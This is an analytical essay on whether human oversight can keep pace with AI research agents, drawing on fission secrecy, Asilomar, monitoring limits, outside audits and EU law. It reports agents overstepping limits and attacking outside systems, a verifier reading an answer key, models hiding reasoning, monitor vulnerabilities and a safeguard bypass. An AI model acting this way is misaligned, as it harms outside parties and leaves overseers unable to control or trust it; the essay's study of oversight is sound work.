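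The rule arXiv introduced in October is a delay of this doubtful kind. It allows each submitter two papers a month and three under consideration at once, and rejected papers count towards the total. Moderators don't check whether a paper is correct, so the rule treats a careful author's third paper the same as a careless author's. Avasthi (2026) objects that the amount of science entering the record now depends on volunteers' time instead of how much science people are doing, though she accepts that the moderators face a serious problem. Boboris calls the limit a stopgap while arXiv improves its tools, which is a fair defence for a few months. It would be a poor permanent rule because it limits the number of papers without giving arXiv any information about them.

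### What each view predicts

People who think agents can do without institutions should expect something close to the last row of the first table. With no journal or committee to wait for, usable results should arrive almost as fast as agents can produce them, and agents should find and fix mistakes before they do much damage. It would count against this view if the number of drafts grew rapidly but the number of results anyone used did not.

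Advocates of institutions for agents would predict that agents working without rules start fast, then slow down as they duplicate one another's work and build on errors. Agents with review and funding rules should take longer per result but eventually overtake those without them. Asaria and colleagues plan to compare a swarm, a planner and their society, which could test this prediction if they measure how long useful results take as well as how good the results are.

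If human judgment is indispensable, the speed of reliable research will depend on how much work people can review and take responsibility for. Faster agents would leave more results waiting for review, and skipping that review would only postpone the work, since someone would have to find the errors later. This argument would be much weaker if results checked by agents needed correction no more often than results checked by people.

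These predictions could be tested by measuring the time from the start of a project until another group successfully uses the result, along with the share of results that later fail. Counting papers or hours saved can't distinguish them. A fair test would randomly assign several hundred agent results from one field to immediate release, review by agents or review by people. Researchers could then follow all three sets for a year or two and add any time that people or agents lost to errors to the total. The field would need to be one where no program can determine whether a result is correct. In mathematics, where Lean can check a proof within hours, all three sets might do almost equally well.

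## What happens to human oversight of automated research

The months that journals and committees add to a piece of research also give people outside the field time to find out about it. Scientific publishing made some oversight of scientists possible, although nobody designed it to. Governments, rival laboratories and worried neighbours could learn from a paper what its authors could now do and whom to question. Critics with no stake in the work could also read it and, because the next experiment usually took months, object before anyone ran it.

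Physicists around 1940 and biologists in 1975 found out how well this worked when the research itself was dangerous.

### The fission papers

In January 1939 Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann reported in a German journal that uranium bombarded with neutrons produced barium, a much lighter element. Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch explained that the uranium nucleus had split. If splitting released more neutrons, those neutrons could split more nuclei in a chain reaction, and perhaps power a bomb. The physicist Leo Szilard asked colleagues in New York and Paris not to publish whether it did, but Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris published its findings in March. In April two scientists in Hamburg wrote to the German War Office about a possible nuclear explosive.

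Physicists went on publishing for another year. In June 1940 the *Physical Review* printed the discovery of element 93, a step towards plutonium, and British physicists protested. The American physicist Gregory Breit then arranged for journal editors to send fission papers to a committee, which asked authors to hold back the sensitive ones. The authors kept their priority, because the journals recorded when each paper had arrived. Several of these papers appeared in 1946.

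Secrecy may have kept German physicists from correcting an important error. Enrico Fermi's group in New York had found that pure graphite absorbs few neutrons, which made it suitable for a reactor, but did not publish the result. In 1941 Walther Bothe in Heidelberg measured much higher absorption, probably because his graphite was impure, and the German project relied on scarce heavy water instead. Historians disagree about how much difference this made. Secrecy also drew Soviet attention to the research. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that Western journals had stopped printing fission papers, and he wrote to Stalin to urge work on a bomb.

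Withholding the papers was probably right, given who else would have read them. But it meant that almost the only people who knew enough to criticise the project were the scientists working on it, and they had no audience. In July 1945 Szilard and dozens of colleagues in Chicago signed a petition asking President Truman to limit the bomb's use against Japan, but it did not reach him before the bombings.

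### Asilomar

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents into a common gut bacterium. Robert Pollack, who worked at a laboratory across the country, heard about the plan from one of Berg's students and called Berg to object. Berg put the experiment off. In July 1974 he and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone certain kinds of gene splicing until they had discussed the risks, and as far as anyone knows, all of them complied.

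About 140 scientists met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the California coast. A few lawyers and more than a dozen journalists also attended. The scientists agreed that most experiments could restart, but that those judged riskier would require more secure laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them. They ruled out a few experiments altogether. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health turned the recommendations into guidelines for the research it funded.

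Most of the people judging the risk wanted to do the experiments, and they left biological weapons off the agenda. The city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, was not satisfied, and in the summer of 1976 it halted the riskier work at Harvard and MIT for several months while a panel of residents investigated. The council could do this only because it knew what Harvard was planning.

The pause held partly because few laboratories had the technique and their members knew one another. In 2008 Berg wrote that such a meeting would be harder to repeat, because many researchers in the field now worked for companies with commercial interests to protect.

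### What is left inside a company

A company that runs research agents may publish nothing, for the commercial reasons that once made craftsmen hide their recipes. Outsiders then have no paper to read or author to question, and may not even know the research took place.

They also have much less time. Seven months passed between Berg's letter and the meeting at Asilomar. In seven months, OpenAI could repeat its 88-hour Navier–Stokes run nearly sixty times.

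Breit's committee could intercept fission papers because physicists sent them to editors before most other people saw them. Gusev and Bernal Neira point out that when agents both do the research and review it, nobody asks whether a result should be produced or released unless someone adds that step. Checking for errors can't replace it, because some results are dangerous only if they are correct. They cite a drug-discovery model that was set to seek toxicity instead of avoiding it. In under six hours, it proposed tens of thousands of candidate molecules, including known nerve agents.

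Even the company running the agents may be slow to notice a problem. In the July 2026 incident, OpenAI's agents organised themselves toward unauthorised ends, and The Decoder reported that at least a week passed before the company realised its own models were responsible. By then, the organisation the agents had harmed had contacted the FBI.

Outside critics can still make their own discoveries. *Suspicious Minds*, a commentary on law and AI (O'Keefe and Winter, 2026), mentions independent researchers who found that OpenAI agents had also attacked a software service in May. But in both cases the agents had left traces on other people's computers, and outsiders have no such traces to find when research stays on a company's own machines.

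### Whether agents are easier to watch than people

An operator who keeps every message, program and discarded result has a far better record of the agents' work than any human laboratory leaves. If something looks odd, the operator can question a copy of the agent without disturbing the original, or rerun the episode with one rule changed. Few human laboratories would accept this much surveillance. An institution made of agents could therefore be easier to inspect than the Royal Society was, and Törnberg counts this as a reason for building such institutions in software.

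Somebody has to read the records, but the agents in the Navier–Stokes run wrote roughly 100 billion words in 88 hours. A person reading 250 words a minute, eight hours a day, 250 days a year, would need more than 3,000 years to finish.

A random sample of agents' records is likely to include common faults but miss rare ones. Suppose that 1,000 of 10,000 agents have fabricated a result. An auditor who reads the records of 30 agents has a 96% chance of reading at least one fabricator's records. If only ten agents are misbehaving, an auditor who reads the records of 300 has a 26% chance of including at least one of the ten.

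Another AI system could review everything the agents do and alert people to whatever looks suspicious, but people would still have to check the alerts. Suppose the agents take a million actions a day, ten of them harmful. A monitor that catches nine of the ten and wrongly flags one in a thousand harmless actions will produce about 1,009 alerts a day, only nine of them correct. A company with enough staff could check them all, but the number of alerts grows with the number of agents.

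Monitoring also depends on the agents leaving evidence of what they are doing. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK government's AI Security Institute defines a system's monitorability as how far people can tell, from its actions, outputs and other evidence, what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. One important source of evidence is the chain of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before it acts.

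In May 2026, AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* introduced a report on how oversight might deteriorate, based on 25 expert interviews. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) presents the institute's measurements since then from pre-release model tests. Many of the properties that monitoring relies on are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

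OpenAI's Astra is an example. According to The Stack, the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said the institute had found that Astra could solve "significantly harder problems without showing its reasoning" and had more control over what its visible reasoning contained. An auditor of a research agent like this could still see which experiments it ran, but might not learn why it chose them or why it dropped one that was going badly.

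Automated monitors also rely on the reasoning an agent writes down. According to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a typical monitor is itself a leading AI model that reviews the agent's actions and the reasoning it writes down to plan them. If the agent does more of its reasoning without writing it down, the monitor has little besides the actions to judge.

The monitors also have faults. Two invited testers, one from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent three weeks trying to defeat the monitoring system that OpenAI uses on its internal agents. They found several new vulnerabilities. Even a complete archive and a working monitor therefore don't guarantee that anyone will notice a problem.

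### Controlling budgets and keeping records

People can't follow everything the agents do, but Gusev and Bernal Neira argue that people can still stay in control. No chess player can follow the best chess programs, yet people still decide what the programs are for. On this view, people should set a run's goals, be able to stop it, and leave the choice of individual tasks to the agents, as the mayor of Research City does.

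Control of this kind would let overseers see what the agents had permission to study and how much computing they used, so a sudden rise in spending would stand out. Overseers would not see most of what the agents did with the money. They could not have learned from Research City's budget that one agent had cited another lab's experiment as its own. This control slows research only a little, because nobody has to approve each step. But cutting the budget is a crude way to slow harmful projects, because it slows harmless ones just as much.

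Outsiders gain little from human oversight if the person who sets the budget works for the company and reports only to its managers. Törnberg argues that whoever sets the goals must be accountable to the people those goals affect.

A second proposal is to tie every reported number to the data and program that produced it, as Research City and the community of 936 agents already do. Such records should expose an invented result quickly, because it would have no experiment behind it. Outsiders could also rerun the work without its authors' help.

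A number can have a documented source and still be wrong. In the 936-agent community, a program that was supposed to verify answers looked them up in the answer key, and a link from the result to that program would have been accurate. Links also leave out experiments that never reached a report, unless the operator keeps those too. Software can create the links as the agents work, so they delay research very little. Most of the work comes later, when somebody has to read the programs. Asaria and colleagues concede that a society of agents can produce and fund work faster than anyone can check it.

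### Outside access and named people

Letting outsiders inspect a company's internal research would reveal the most, including information that journal articles would not provide. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a trial in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, the models' raw chains of thought, and private information about how the companies used and monitored AI. METR concluded that the companies' internal agents could plausibly have started a small "rogue deployment", meaning a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not have made it highly resistant to countermeasures.

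Outsiders can test a company's reasoning too. Anthropic had argued that its models, up to and including Claude Opus 4.6, posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which drew on unpublished material from the company, found that the argument did not adequately support this conclusion. METR (2026) then updated its review and said it expected Anthropic to revise the public version of the report.

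So far, the companies have had a large say in the terms of access that determine what outsiders can see. In METR's trial, a company could withdraw without the public knowing until it approved the release of its private information. Companies could also remove private information from the report. METR says it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and that it depends on good relations with the companies. It describes the trial as "not designed to provide robust accountability".

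Outside evaluators also have little time. For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which followed the July incident, three people spent six days in total at OpenAI and looked mostly at one week of events. Access can also end too early. When AISI tested GPT-5.5 in the spring, its experts found a way around the model's safeguards in six hours. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), AISI could not properly test the final version.

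Inspection need not slow research if the agents keep working during it, but the inspectors will then often be assessing models that have already been replaced. METR's review of a report dated February came out on 8 May, and OpenAI replaced GPT-5.6 Sol in only eight weeks. Making the research wait for inspection would be safer but much slower. AISI's experience gives some idea of the delay. In August it reported that agents in one of its cybersecurity tests had gone beyond the limits of their task and acted against real people, and it paused its riskiest tests. On 1 October, AISI announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that most testing could resume, with tighter controls on internet access and real-time monitoring.

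The remaining proposal is to name someone accountable for each result, either a scientist or, as Törnberg suggested, whoever operates the agents. Outsiders would at least know whom to ask, and the person or group named would have something to lose by being careless.

However, a named author can tell readers only what he or she knows about the work. Gusev and Bernal Neira call the approval of someone unable to check a result "a signature rather than a safeguard". They say this applies to them too, because they have read only part of what their agents produced. If understanding each of their 45 potential papers well enough to defend it took two working days, one person would need 90 working days to sign them all, although the agents did the work in weeks.

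A less laborious option would be to make someone accountable for the process instead. That person would have experts check a random sample of results, publish the error rate, and take the blame if the published rate turned out to be false. This seems adequate for a theorem or a simulation that others can rerun. It is less convincing for a result that could hurt people, because even when the average error rate is low, someone could be harmed by relying on one of the wrong results.

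Gusev and Bernal Neira would therefore base the amount of human control in each field on the stakes. They see little reason to hold agents back in mathematics. In dangerous fields, they would place controls on the largest computing runs and on whatever is needed to apply a result in the physical world, such as access to laboratories and materials. Regulators and engineers could also refuse to use a result that nobody understands. Gusev and Bernal Neira admit that none of these controls is secure, since anyone who runs an openly available model can remove its safeguards.

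Sampling, inspection and refusal all depend on people who know the field well enough to notice when something is wrong. Those people learned by doing the small, well-defined projects that agents now do. A research group with a fixed budget has a strong incentive to spend it on computing instead of a doctoral student, and if most groups do so, a field could run out of such people within a generation. Gusev and Bernal Neira want institutions to deliberately pay for more training, though they concede they can't yet say exactly what the extra people will do.

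### People who can object

Pollack could object to Berg's experiment without risking his job, because he worked somewhere else. Inside a company, the people who understand the research best depend on the company for their salaries.

On 9 October 2026, OpenAI said it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) gives both sides' accounts. OpenAI says an investigation found that the three broke clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It has not said publicly what the information was.

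The researchers say OpenAI put its own interests before safety. Korbak says he was told he was dismissed for how he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the July incident. He says talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems monitorable. According to the researchers' letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, he took care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. The letter also says that OpenAI's internal and external statements about the dismissals may have discouraged employees from disagreeing openly about safety.

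Outsiders can't tell which account is right, because OpenAI holds the evidence. Both could be partly true, since someone can break a confidentiality rule while raising a legitimate concern. Either way, the case matters for oversight because investigators with six days in a building depend on employees to tell them where to look, and employees who are unsure what they may say will probably say less. Companies could reduce this uncertainty by agreeing in writing, before an investigation starts, what staff may tell investigators, and by letting someone outside management judge any alleged breach.

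Researchers who object can also resign, but then they lose access to the work. eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* reports an earlier dispute of this kind. OpenAI denied suppressing research and said it had expanded its work on economics. A resignation may alert the public to a disagreement, but outsiders still can't read the unpublished work and decide who was right.

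Agents could raise some objections themselves. In Research City, agents that decline a project have to write down why, and an outside inspector might learn a lot from their reasons. But an operator can ignore an agent that objects or replace it with one that doesn't, and the objecting agent can't take a job at another laboratory.

### Whether European law reaches internal research

A law could require the access that companies now grant voluntarily. The European Union's AI Act imposes duties on the providers of powerful general-purpose models, and a code of practice spells out how to meet them. Under the code, a report on a model's monitorability goes to the EU's AI Office, according to The Next Web's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026). OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, helped write a 2025 paper recommending that developers evaluate and report monitorability.

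However, the Act does not apply to research, testing or development on a model before its provider puts it on the market or into service. Some lawyers argue that this exempts the companies' internal tests, The Next Web reported in October. Testing in real-world conditions is not exempt, but that category does not fit well when an agent gets out of a test and affects other people's systems without anyone intending it. The Act defines such testing as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulation, to gather data and check that the system meets the rules.

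The companies' position is weaker if a version of the same model is already on sale, because the provider's duties then apply to that model, and the code calls for risk assessment throughout a model's life. The exemption concerns research on models themselves, so it is also doubtful whether it covers a company that uses a finished model to do biology.

A separate exemption covers models that a company develops and puts into service solely for scientific research and development. A model that also answers customers' questions could hardly qualify, but one that a company kept for its own research agents might. If so, the models that outsiders know least about would have the strongest case for exemption. Courts have not settled the question, and the European Commission may have to take a position before they do, because it has had the power to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models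 since August 2026.
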